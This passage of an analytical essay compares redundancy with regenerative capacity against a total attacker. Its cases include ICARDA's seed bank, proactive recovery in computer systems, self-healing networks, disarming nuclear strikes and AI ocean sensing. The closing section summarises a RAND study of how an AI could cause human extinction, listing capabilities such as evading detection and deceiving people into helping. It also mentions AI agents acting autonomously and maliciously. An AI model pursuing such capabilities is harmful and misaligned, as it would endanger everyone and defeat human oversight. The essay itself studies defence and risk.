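The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) found that it needed both a seed vault, which provides redundancy by storing spare copies, and a working seed farm, which provides regenerative capacity by growing replacements.

ICARDA ran the seed bank near Aleppo whose staff lost the use of their land. The bank held 141,052 accessions, which are seed samples that each represent a distinct variety or wild population, and normally sent about 25,000 samples a year to researchers, plant breeders and others. ICARDA also kept duplicates in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store at −18 °C inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island. The vault opened in 2008 and now contains more than 1.4 million samples from over 130 seed banks, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022*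 (2026).

Most of ICARDA's staff left Syria in 2012, but a few Syrian employees stayed and shipped another 14,363 accessions to Svalbard by 2014. Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020) reports that 83% of the collection was in the vault by then and that a further 13,939 accessions had gone to Turkey. Other institutes also held older duplicates, so ICARDA lost only 1,657 accessions, just over 1%.

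ICARDA began withdrawing its seeds from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in September 2015 and sent them to new sites in Lebanon and Morocco. The vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017) lists the first two withdrawals as 38,073 and 54,354 accessions. The last withdrawal followed in August 2019, when the vault reported in *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019) that the earlier seeds had germinated well.

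The packets from Svalbard held enough seed to represent each variety but too little to distribute, so staff had to sow the seed and harvest the crop, often more than once. From 2016 they grew more than 30,000 samples a year. Plants that cross-pollinate needed separate enclosures to keep the varieties from mixing. The Lebanese site has 240 of these enclosures, most with bumblebees inside. By the end of the 2019 season, users could order 83,702 accessions, equal to about 59% of the pre-war collection. The Crop Trust expects the work to last until at least 2030.

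This was regeneration by the test of delay. Svalbard had copies of most of the collection all along, but it could not supply seed to people who asked for it, as the seed bank had. Restoring that service took years of farming.

The test of one survivor is trickier because survivors have to be counted separately for each variety. One packet of live seed is usually enough to restore a variety, but barley seed can't restore a lost lentil. A collection of 141,052 accessions with one duplicate of each has only one spare for any given variety, and the 1,657 accessions that ICARDA lost had no usable spare.

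The vault also depends on farms in peacetime. Stored seeds slowly lose the ability to germinate, so each seed bank has to grow fresh ones and send new duplicates. If the vault outlived all the farms and everyone who knew how to run them, its seeds would deteriorate every year with no one to replace them. ICARDA had returned 81,007 accessions to Svalbard by September 2020, rebuilding its backup as well as its working collection.

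ICARDA recovered because it found all five requirements outside Syria. The seeds came from Norway, experienced staff had moved abroad, Lebanon and Morocco provided land, donors paid for equipment, and nobody interfered with the new sites for years. Unlike a total attacker, the armed groups that occupied the old site were not trying to find and destroy the duplicates.

### A constitution that lets anyone call an election

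A constitution might let any citizen call an election if every officeholder is dead. The country could then elect a new president without having kept a spare. The regrowth source would be the people who know the procedure and are willing to follow it.

This fails the test of one survivor, because an election needs voters. It is still hard to defeat by assassination, since the attacker can't know which citizen will call the election, and killing the first to try doesn't stop a second. An attacker would do better to target the other requirements, by breaking up meetings, cutting the communications that voters use to agree on a date, or persuading people that the result won't count.

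The rule could also defeat its own purpose. If citizens in three cities each call an election for a different day, the country may end up with three presidents. Woods calls this working at cross-purposes, when groups each do something sensible locally that undermines what they all want. The constitution would need a further rule, such as that the earliest announcement wins, and people would need a way to learn which announcement came first.

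If only the speaker of parliament may call the election to replace killed officeholders, the government still has regenerative capacity, but that capacity has no redundancy. An attacker then has to kill the speaker as well as the officeholders, which is barely harder than killing the officeholders alone.

### Whether regeneration is only redundancy among regrowth sources

A sceptic could say that these examples contain nothing new, because regenerative capacity is just redundancy among the sources of regrowth. A planarian that can recover from one neoblast is a 1-of-n system whose copies are neoblasts. The binomial formula for spare servers also gives the chance that enough neoblasts survive, and common-cause failures undermine that calculation in the same way. An attacker that hits every copy still wins, so one that strikes everything at once only needs to add the regrowth sources to its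 targets.

The sceptic is right that nothing regrows if no regrowth source survives, as the irradiated worms demonstrated. The distinction between redundancy and regenerative capacity is worth keeping only if it changes what an attacker has to do to reach that point. The two probably differ in how many survivors the system needs, how easily the attacker can recognize them, and how long they take to restore the function.

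Suppose a country has 100 engineers who can run its power grid and needs at least 20 of them to keep the grid running. An attack kills each engineer with 95% probability, independently of the others.

| What the country needs | Chance that enough engineers survive |
|---|---|
| 20 engineers, to keep the grid running now | About 1 in 10 million |
| 5 engineers, to train replacements | 56% |
| 1 engineer, to train replacements | 99.4% |

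The lights almost certainly go out, but they almost certainly come back on eventually if one surviving engineer can train replacements. Regenerative capacity gives the same 100 people two thresholds, a high one for running the grid today and a low one for running it again later. A sceptic can correctly point out that redundant systems may also need only one survivor, as with house keys, and that the table merely compares different values of k, but here both values apply to the same group. An attacker has to kill 81 engineers to cause a blackout. To make it permanent, the attacker has to kill all 100 and then deal with anybody who could learn the job from a manual.

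A weaker argument for regenerative capacity is that an attacker may not recognise the sources of regrowth. Working parts can often be found by what they do, such as a transmitter by its signal or a commander by the orders they give, while a retired engineer or a manual in a library may attract no attention until needed. But other sources, such as military academies and the Svalbard seed vault, are publicly known. Being hard to recognise also doesn't protect against indiscriminate attacks. Radiation kills neoblasts without anyone having to locate them individually, and an attacker that means to kill everyone doesn't need to know which people could rebuild.

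Regrowth takes time, which tends to favour the attacker. A spare takes over at once, so an attacker that misses one faces a system that still works. An attacker that misses a regrowth source may have weeks or years to find it, and rebuilding can reveal the survivors, for instance when a new class of grid engineers starts to meet. The attacker must then keep survivors from rebuilding after the first strike, which is called suppression and requires patience and continued presence more than speed. Fishing fleets never came close to catching every sturgeon at once, but they still reduced the population to a level from which it did not recover.

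Another difference is that the source of regrowth can sometimes be regrown. If an attacker destroys the officer school, retired officers can found another. If they are dead too, people who have never served can start from books, though they will make many mistakes. A planarian has no such backup, because no other cell in its body can turn into a neoblast. Where a backup exists, it usually consists of more people, who are harder to identify, but they take longer to produce anything useful, and the attacker can strike again in the meantime.

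## The race between destruction and regrowth

If an attacker strikes again before the survivors have rebuilt, it faces fewer units than it did the first time. Whether repeated attacks eventually destroy them all depends on how many units each attack spares, how fast the survivors multiply, and how long the attacker waits between attacks.

### Recovery from one blow

Suppose a share s of a population survives an attack and then grows at a constant rate r. After time t the population is s·eʳᵗ times its original size, so it returns to full size after

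t = ln(1/s) / r

In a hypothetical organization of 1,000 cells, each cell is a small group that can recruit and train another. An attack destroys all but 5% of them, and the number of cells then doubles every 60 days, so r is about 1.16% a day. The 50 survivors need a little over four doublings to reach 1,000 again, which takes about 259 days.

Recovery time depends on the logarithm of s, the surviving share, so a more thorough attack delays recovery only moderately. Leaving five cells instead of 50 adds 199 days, and leaving six instead of five makes almost no difference. Destroying the last cell is the exception, because an organization with no survivors never recovers. The growth rate has a larger effect. If the cells doubled every 30 days, recovery would take half as long, and the attacker would have to cut the surviving share from 5% to 0.25% to offset that.

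The formula doesn't contain the original size. A million cells would take the same 259 days to recover from a blow that spared 5%.

### Repeated blows

If the attacker strikes at intervals of T, each cycle multiplies the number of cells by s·eʳᵀ. This factor equals 1 when T is the recovery time of 259 days, so repeated strikes wear the organization down only if they come less than 259 days apart. Yearly strikes fail because the organization recovers fully more than three months before each one.

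If blows come every 180 days, the survivors double three times between them, growing eightfold. Since 5% of cells survive each blow, the number present at each blow is 40% (8 × 5%) of the number at the one before. The last column of the table assumes that each cell has an independent 5% chance of surviving each blow and that survivors always double on schedule.

| Blow | Average number of cells before it | Average number after it | Chance that none are left |
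|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 160 | 8 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 64 | 3.2 | 8% |
| 5 | 26 | 1.3 | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.2 | 85% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 94% |

The organization is probably gone by the sixth blow and almost certainly by the eighth, three and a half years after the first. The attacker misses one cell in twenty every time, but it wins because it returns before the organization has replaced the cells it lost. The organization could keep up with its losses if it doubled every 41 days instead of 60, or if each blow spared more than 12.5% of the cells.

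A large population that regrows slowly is in more danger than its size suggests. A population of one million that doubles every 25 years is growing fast by historical standards. If a blow spares 5% of it, the 50,000 survivors are enough to rebuild, but they need 108 years to do so. An attacker can wait ten years between blows and still leave, on average, only about one survivor after the fifth. This population is a thousand times larger than the organization of cells, and the blows are twenty times further apart, yet fewer blows are needed to destroy it.

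### When survivors are unlucky

A population that grows on average can still die out if its few survivors have bad luck. Mathematicians model this with the birth–death process, in which each unit produces another at rate b and dies at rate d, independently of the rest. The rate d can include deaths from a continuing attack.

Let q be the chance that one unit's line eventually dies out. The next event is either the unit's death, with probability d/(b + d), or a birth, with probability b/(b + d). After a birth there are two units, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore

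q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]·q²

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. When births outpace deaths, the chance that a single survivor's line dies out is d/b, and the chance that the lines of n survivors all die out is (d/b)ⁿ. If births are twice as frequent as deaths, this chance is one half for a single survivor and 1 in 1,024 for ten. If births exceed deaths by just 10%, it is still 39% for ten survivors, and it takes about 50 to bring it below 1%.

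The planarians that received one transplanted stem cell recovered about one time in six. If each cell had that chance independently, four cells would give a worm slightly better than even odds of recovery. This roughly agrees with the biologists' separate estimate that three to five cells can be enough, although a transplanted cell may do worse than one of the worm's own.

When deaths outpace births, extinction is certain, and a large starting population delays it very little. The expected time to extinction is roughly ln(n)/(d − b) plus a constant, where n is the starting population and d and b are the death and birth rates per unit. If each unit dies at a rate of two a year and reproduces at a rate of one a year, a population of 1,000 lasts about seven years on average and a population of a million about fourteen.

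Size therefore protects a population against bad luck but hardly at all against a death rate that stays above its birth rate. Slow breeders are easier to push into decline because their births only slightly exceed their ordinary deaths. If a population normally grows by 2% a year, an attacker that kills 3% a year will make it shrink. But at a net loss of about 1% a year, a million people would take over a thousand years to die out, and the attacker would have to keep killing throughout.

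### Machines that return to a clean state

Computer scientists have worked out exact conditions for winning a similar race. In proactive security, machines regularly return to a clean state, even when no one suspects that an attacker controls them.

In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) considered an attacker that moves from machine to machine. It can control only a certain fraction of the network at any one time, but over the years it may control every machine in turn. When the attacker leaves a machine, that machine erases its working memory and reloads its software from memory that nobody can alter. They proved that the network can keep its data correct and secret for as long as it runs, provided the fraction is small enough and recovery keeps pace with infection. If recovery falls behind, the attacker eventually controls the whole network, which they call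 "a hopeless case".

Even after the software is reloaded, an attacker still has whatever it has already read. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues solved this problem for secrets such as an encryption system's master key in their 1995 paper *Proactive Secret Sharing*. They started from an existing method of splitting a secret among several servers. Suppose the secret is 7. The owner draws a random straight line that has height 7 at zero, such as 7 + 3x, and gives three servers one share each, which are the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3 (10, 13 and 16). Any two servers can together work out the line and read off the secret. In the full scheme the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, so one share alone reveals nothing about the secret.

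To renew the shares, the servers add a random line that passes through zero, such as 5x. The shares become 15, 23 and 31, while the secret remains 7. If an attacker stole the first server's share before the renewal and the second server's share afterwards, it has 10 and 23, and the line through them gives the wrong secret, −3. The added line is the sum of random lines contributed by each server, so no server knows it, and all of them erase their old shares. For secrets that take more than two servers to recover, the owner uses a curve instead of a line.

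Without renewal, an attacker could steal shares one by one over the life of the secret. Herzberg and colleagues point out that if the secret has to last five years and the servers renew their shares weekly, the attacker has one week instead of five years to break into enough servers. The same time limit applies to destroying the secret, because the servers also rebuild lost or corrupted shares. The scheme works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half the servers in any one renewal period.

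### The window of vulnerability

A working service is harder to protect than a stored secret because the machines also have to agree on what has happened. Castro and Liskov built a file system that runs on several machines and keeps working when some of them are "Byzantine", meaning they may do anything, including send false messages (*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, 2002).

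This requires more than two-thirds of the machines to be honest. With four machines, the system must be able to act after hearing from three, because the fourth may be down. If three machines record a change and a user later consults three, at least two machines are in both groups. One of those may lie, but the other is honest and has the right answer. With three machines, the system would have to act after hearing from two, and the only machine in both groups might be the liar.

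Without recovery, an attacker could take over one of the four machines this year and another next year, and the system would fail. Castro and Liskov therefore made each machine go through the following steps every few minutes:

1. A timer that an attacker can't alter without physical access interrupts the machine.
2. A small program in read-only memory saves the machine's data and restarts it with clean software. If the machine's own copy of the software is corrupt, it can fetch another from the rest.
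3. The machine changes its encryption keys, so that an attacker who copied the old ones can no longer impersonate it.
4. The machine compares its data with what the others hold and replaces anything corrupt or out of date.

Machines restart on a schedule because an attacker can control one that appears to behave normally. They take turns because restarting too many at once would interrupt the service even without an attack.

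The system can survive any number of break-ins over its life if fewer than a third of the machines fall within one window of vulnerability. The length of the window is

Tv = 2Tk + Tr

where Tk is the longest time between key changes and Tr is the longest time from a machine's failure to its recovery. Suppose recovery takes one minute and each machine's turn comes every four minutes. An attacker that breaks in at the start of a cycle can keep the machine for about five minutes. If the keys change every 15 seconds, the window is about five and a half minutes. In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, an earlier paper on the design, Castro and Liskov achieved windows of two to ten minutes with little delay to users.

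Renewal can keep an attacker that breaks into one of four machines every hour from ever controlling two at once, even after 8,760 break-ins in a year. But if the attacker takes two machines in the same minute, it defeats the system before the first is due for renewal again. The machines can still restart with clean software afterwards, but there may not be enough uncorrupted copies of the data left to restore it.

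In the cell model, fewer survivors produce fewer replacements. Proactive recovery doesn't slow down like this, because each machine has its own source of clean software. But the attacker must not reach that source. Castro and Liskov assume that each machine has a protected chip for its private key, read-only memory and a tamper-resistant timer, and they expect these protections to work only against an attacker without physical access.

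An attacker may also be able to lengthen the window by flooding the network with traffic, slowing recovery. The machines can time each recovery and alert an administrator, but Castro and Liskov could not guarantee any limit on the window during such an attack. They also concede there is "little benefit" in their method if the machines tend to fail together. NotPetya spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes, less time than the longer of their windows.

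After a successful recovery, the clean software still has the flaw that let the attacker in. Castro and Liskov suggest producing a slightly different version at each recovery, so that the attacker has only a few minutes to break each one.

Recent work treats captured machines more cautiously. *Beyond Leaderless* (2026) lets an attacker crash any number of machines over time, provided only a limited number are down at once, because a crashed machine keeps its secrets and can return. A captured machine counts permanently against the system's limit. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) adds a recovery procedure for use after an attacker has made honest machines accept contradictory records. The procedure takes time proportional to the number of faulty machines, and with it a system can survive exceeding the usual limit if the attacker's share then stays within further bounds.

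### Networks that reconnect themselves

A network can stop working even when most of its nodes survive, because the survivors can no longer reach each other. Physicists and computer scientists have simulated how well networks reconnect after such damage. In *Disaster Management in Scale-Free Networks*, Rezaei, Sarshar and colleagues distinguish an instantaneous attack from a progressive one, which proceeds at a rate comparable to the network's response time. They studied scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most nodes have only a few.

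One simulation of an instantaneous attack removed every node with more than 50 links from a network of 50,000 nodes. The largest connected piece that remained had 371 nodes. Each remaining node then had one chance to form a link to another chosen at random. When only 5% of these attempts succeeded, the largest piece grew to more than 20,000 nodes. So few links were enough because the fragments varied greatly in size, and random links quickly join the larger ones.

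Rezaei and colleagues simulated a progressive attack on a growing network. Each time a new node joined, the attacker had some chance of deleting a node, favouring those with the most links. The deleted node's neighbours then replaced the links they had lost. Even when the chance of deletion was 30%, over 97% of the nodes remained in one connected piece. However, the simulations also let each deleted node rejoin as a new one, which helps the defender.

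A gradual attack can do damage that a sudden one does not. The same researchers describe how a growing scale-free network stays connected after suddenly losing randomly chosen nodes. If random deletions continue while it grows, it stays connected but loses its hubs, unless the surviving nodes replace their lost links.

*Spatially self-organized resilient networks by a distributed cooperative mechanism* (Hayashi, 2016) found that a simulated network's recovery depended on the interval between attacks, much as it does for the cells. One node joined the network at each step, and the attacker periodically removed the node with the most links. When a node was removed every ten steps, the network's resistance to further attack fell at first and then recovered. When one was removed every five steps, the network lost the structure that had made it robust, in which nodes tend to link to others with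 a similar number of links. It was still gaining five nodes for every one it lost, so growth in numbers didn't guarantee that it would recover its robustness.

The number of spare links a network needs depends on its shape and on how the attacker chooses targets. In *Self-healing networks*, Quattrociocchi, Caldarelli and Scala (2013) simulated systems that distribute something like water or electricity from one source to 10,000 nodes, with some unused links on standby. With 10% of the possible backup links available, a scale-free network restored service to nearly every node after about 400 random link failures. A square grid, which is closer to real infrastructure, lost about 90% of its nodes after the same number of failures, and adding more backups made no noticeable difference. Replacing some of the grid's links with long-distance ones helped considerably. These failures were random,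 but an attacker could have cut off every node in the scale-free network by isolating the source, which was its largest hub.

Hayashi, Tanaka and Matsukubo (2020), in *Effective Self-Healing Networks against Attacks or Disasters in Resource Allocation Control*, removed up to 90% of the nodes from maps of the world's air routes and of part of the internet, always taking the best-connected node next. The surviving nodes around each gap then linked up in a ring and added further links across it. Nearly all the surviving nodes ended up in one connected network if they could make at least half as many new links as the attack had destroyed. With a tenth as many, they sometimes couldn't complete the rings.

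Links also need somewhere to attach, and in that version some airports would have needed hundreds of extra connections. Hayashi, Tanaka and Matsukubo (2022), in *More Tolerant Reconstructed Networks by Self-Healing against Attacks in Saving Resource*, got almost the same connectivity with at most five extra connections per node. When at least half of the lost links were restored, the new networks could withstand further attacks better than the originals because they no longer depended on a few large hubs.

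These networks reconnect the surviving nodes without replacing the lost ones. After an attack that removes 90% of 2,905 airports, a perfectly healed network consists of the remaining 290 or so, all able to reach each other. The simulated attacker also waits for healing to finish before it strikes again.

### What the models leave out

The cell calculation assumes a constant growth rate, but growth often slows as an organization runs short of recruits or money. Suppose the cells double every 60 days until there are 250 of them and every 120 days after that. Recovery then takes 379 days instead of 259. Yearly blows would still not destroy the organization, but they would hold it to about 850 cells. Growth can also start slowly if the blow killed the best trainers or left the survivors too scattered to find each other.

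Computer defenders don't have to restore machines at a constant rate either. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes TOLERANCE, a system that uses feedback to decide when to restore machines and also adjusts how many copies it runs. This may avoid needless restarts, but an attacker that leaves no suspicious signs may be able to stay longer than it could under a fixed schedule.

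The models of cells and machines also treat all units as identical. Suppose instead that 950 of the 1,000 cells are easy to find and 50 are so well hidden that the attacker never finds them. The first blow leaves 50 cells, as before, and so does every later one, even if all the new cells are easy to find. The organization alternates between 50 and 400 cells indefinitely instead of dying out. But if only ten cells know how to recruit, a blow that spares 5% of all cells has about a 60% chance of killing all ten, and the other survivors can't replace anyone.

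In these models, neither side learns from one blow to the next, but a small improvement by either side can reverse the result. An organization that keeps 5% of its cells after each yearly blow survives, but it is destroyed if the attacker uses captured records to cut that share to 1%. If the blows come every 180 days, 5% is too few, but the organization can hold out if it learns to hide well enough to keep 13%.

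## What it takes to hit everything at once

A total attacker avoids a long race against regrowth, but to do so it has to meet five demands:

1. Find every target.
2. Reach and destroy every target it has found.
3. Strike before warning spreads, so that the remaining targets can't move, hide or fight back.
4. Be sure of the result, which means knowing which targets survived.
5. Follow up on the ones it missed.

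Strategists have studied these demands most closely for the disarming first strike, in which one nuclear power tries to destroy all of another's nuclear weapons before the other can use them. Even a few surviving weapons are enough to make such an attack a disaster for the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that one missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker probably can't win any meaningful victory if even one submarine escapes.

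### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons. The attacker has a 99% chance of finding each one, a 99% chance of destroying it once found, and a 99% chance of doing so before the owner moves or fires it. Multiplying these gives a 97% chance of success against each weapon. On average nine weapons survive, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 9,300.

For a 90% chance of leaving no weapons, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.965% on each. All three steps would then have to work about 99.988% of the time. The more targets there are, the fewer failures the attacker can afford:

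| Targets | Average survivors at 97% success | Chance of no survivors at 97% success | Failure rate that gives a 90% chance of no survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 74% | 1 in 95 |
| 300 | 9 | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 2,850 |
| 10,000 | 300 | Practically zero | 1 in 95,000 |

Keeping the attack secret also becomes harder. If each of 300 strikes has a one in a thousand chance of alerting the defender too early, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. Judging the damage becomes harder too. An attacker whose damage reports are wrong 1% of the time will misjudge about three of the 300 targets, and has only a 5% chance of judging them all correctly.

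If the attacker strikes the survivors again with the same 97% success rate, it has a 76% chance of leaving none. But it has to know which weapons survived and hit them before anyone fires them. The calculation also assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, but a submarine that escaped because the attacker couldn't find it will probably escape again.

### Wohlstetter on ten bombers and 400 bases

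In the 1950s many Western commentators thought a disarming strike was hopeless. The columnist Joseph Alsop called the aggressor's problem "astronomically difficult", because the Soviet Union would have to hit at least 400 American bomber bases in NATO countries, and many more elsewhere, in a very short time. Wohlstetter (1958) replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that Alsop had overstated the number of bases more than tenfold, and that a great power could afford to fire a thousand missiles or more.

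Another journalist, Richard Rovere, thought that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the defender kept the bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside a bomb's crater, each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving. Rovere had counted the weapons the defender owned before the attack, but deterrence depends on how many would be left afterwards.

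Wohlstetter was also sceptical of dispersal as the main defence. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it on the ground cost about $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker could spend a tenth as much as the defender. Spreading the bases around the world did little to prevent a simultaneous strike, because an attacker could time ballistic missiles to land at almost the same moment in Okinawa, Britain, California and Ohio. Dispersal did help with warning, since the attacker needed a larger raid, which was easier to detect.

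A first strike can succeed without destroying every weapon. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles a retaliatory force has to clear: it must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. An attacker can stop it at any of them. He thought missile submarines would do well at surviving but might never receive the order, because the enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the communication centres.

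Governments can respond by automating the order to retaliate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses systems such as the Soviet Dead Hand, which help ensure retaliation even if a first strike cripples a country's command network. An attacker that planned to win by destroying the headquarters would then have to disable the automatic system too.

### Better aim against missile silos

The American and Soviet arsenals later grew to tens of thousands of warheads. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press write in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that the number of targets virtually guaranteed that a disarming strike would fail during the Cold War. They think this protection has since weakened. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States could conceivably disarm Russia or China. The arms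 control researcher Pavel Podvig disputed their assumptions about Russian forces in *Open to question* (2006), arguing that Russia's road-mobile missiles would have a good chance of surviving if their crews operated them properly.

In a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press describe three ways to protect an arsenal: hardening (such as putting missiles in reinforced silos), concealment, and redundancy. They argue that accuracy has largely defeated hardening. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today, so they think a plausible strike could eliminate 200 silos.

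If warheads fail independently, their figures imply the following for an attack on 200 silos.

| Warheads per silo, at 90% each | Average silos surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 98% |

A silo targeted by three warheads has a one in a thousand chance of surviving. At the 1985 success rate, the attacker would have needed 74 warheads per silo for the same result, or nearly 15,000 in all. It could not have used that many, because the explosion of one warhead can destroy or deflect others arriving at the same target, which strategists call fratricide. Lieber and Press think this problem has disappeared, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. Fratricide mattered when a warhead missed its target, exploded nearby and prevented an immediate second attempt. Some modern warheads will fail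 in flight, but almost none will miss, so an attacker can assign several to each silo.

Silos don't move, so the attacker knows where they are. Mobile launchers and submarines are easy to destroy but hard to locate. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have made mobile missiles easier to find. They also argue that at times in the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

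Ludvik broadly agrees about the trend but finds the evidence on concealment weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War data because of secrecy about modern submarines. They also mapped how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but acknowledge in a footnote that the results don't carry over to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

### Whether AI can find the submarines

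Several analysts expect AI to make hidden weapons easier to find. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that warheads, missiles and submarines may become much easier to locate, and that nuclear powers might respond by moving closer to hair-trigger alert. *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University, concluded that the task of keeping missile submarines hidden "may be insuperable". According to Asia Times, a researcher named Stupples forecasts that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s.

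Submarines are hard to find because water blocks most of the signals that work in air. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Winter-Levy says modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. The usual argument that AI could find them is that it could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, including sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites that look for wakes. But the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

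The most recent detailed study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), found that only one application of the technologies in this debate can improve detection, which is using AI to process the sounds that passive sonar picks up. Sanchez calls this advance evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about American submarines, which can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Hunting them would take enormous military spending, and the outcome would be highly uncertain. Submarines may also be getting harder to find, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it covered.

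Even a large improvement in detection may not be enough to destroy every submarine. Asia Times mentions Chinese articles describing a system that would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, point out that the system would need many layers of connected sensors. If a country had ten submarines at sea and each independently had a 5% chance of surviving, there would be a 40% chance that at least one survived.

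Mobile missiles on land are probably more exposed than submarines, because radar works there. *AI and ISR*, an online forum post, cites researchers who think a moderately large group of radar satellites could watch most likely deployment areas almost continuously. But crews can hide launchers in tunnels or under bridges, and *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* lists decoys, night movement and attacks on the satellites as other countermeasures. An attacker would need to overcome all these countermeasures for every launcher at the same moment as it found every submarine.

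Forecasts for decades ahead are less certain than the physics behind them. Better software can't make seawater transparent to radar, but it might help someone invent a detection method nobody has considered. Lalwani, a former White House technology official, accepts that very fast AI progress could change the conclusion. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the danger more seriously, and notes that an attacker with working missile defences may not have to destroy every weapon on the ground.

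The attacker also has to believe that its list of targets is complete. Lalwani asks whether an American president would accept an AI system's claim to know with "100% certainty" where all of China's nuclear weapons are. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, another forum post, argues that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible without making it certain enough to justify the risk. A government can't test the whole plan in advance, and a strike that misses one submarine may leave the government worse off than not striking.

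### Eight survivors out of 8.3 billion

Killing everyone is far harder. Suppose each of the world's 8.3 billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping. On average, about eight would survive, and the chance that nobody survived would be about 1 in 4,000. To have a 90% chance of leaving no survivors, the attacker would have to reduce each person's chance of escape to about one in 79 billion.

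Independence is a poor assumption here, and dropping it can raise or lower the estimated chance that nobody survives. The estimate rises if one cause could reach everybody. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the attacker has a method nobody can escape, the chance of no survivors is at least 10%, about 400 times the figure above.

People who live in an unusual place may all escape for the same reason. An attacker might miss one person in a billion in cities but half the people on remote islands. If there is a 10% chance that it overlooks one inhabited island completely, it has at least a 10% chance of failing, however thorough it is elsewhere. People who learn of deaths in other countries will also isolate themselves if they can, which raises their chance of escape as the attack goes on.

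Suppose the average number of survivors is still about eight, but people escape only in whole communities of 1,000. Then nobody would survive in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, at least 1,000 people would survive together, and they would have a much better chance of rebuilding a population than eight strangers on different continents.

### The RAND study of human extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They asked only whether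 an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as success.

They examined three kinds of threat:

| Threat | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and dispersed for the world's roughly 12,000 warheads |
| Engineered pandemic | Cannot be ruled out, but the team could not say whether it was likely | Some communities would isolate themselves |
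| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's role in it is unclear | Hiding a very large industrial effort from human observers |

Each of the three methods presents the attacker with a different obstacle. Nuclear weapons can't reach everybody. A pandemic might reach nearly everybody without the attacker having to find them, but the attacker would still have to go after isolated communities. Making the whole planet too hot to live on would remove the need to find anyone, much as radiation killed the flatworms' stem cells wherever they were. But heating the planet is slow, so the attacker would have to keep people from noticing and stopping it.

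The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction by any of these routes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists them from the report:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to connect with key physical systems through computers
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection

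The attacker needs the third capability for the follow-up. If a pandemic killed most people, the electricity and data centres that today's AI depends on would almost certainly shut down before the attacker had dealt with the survivors. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

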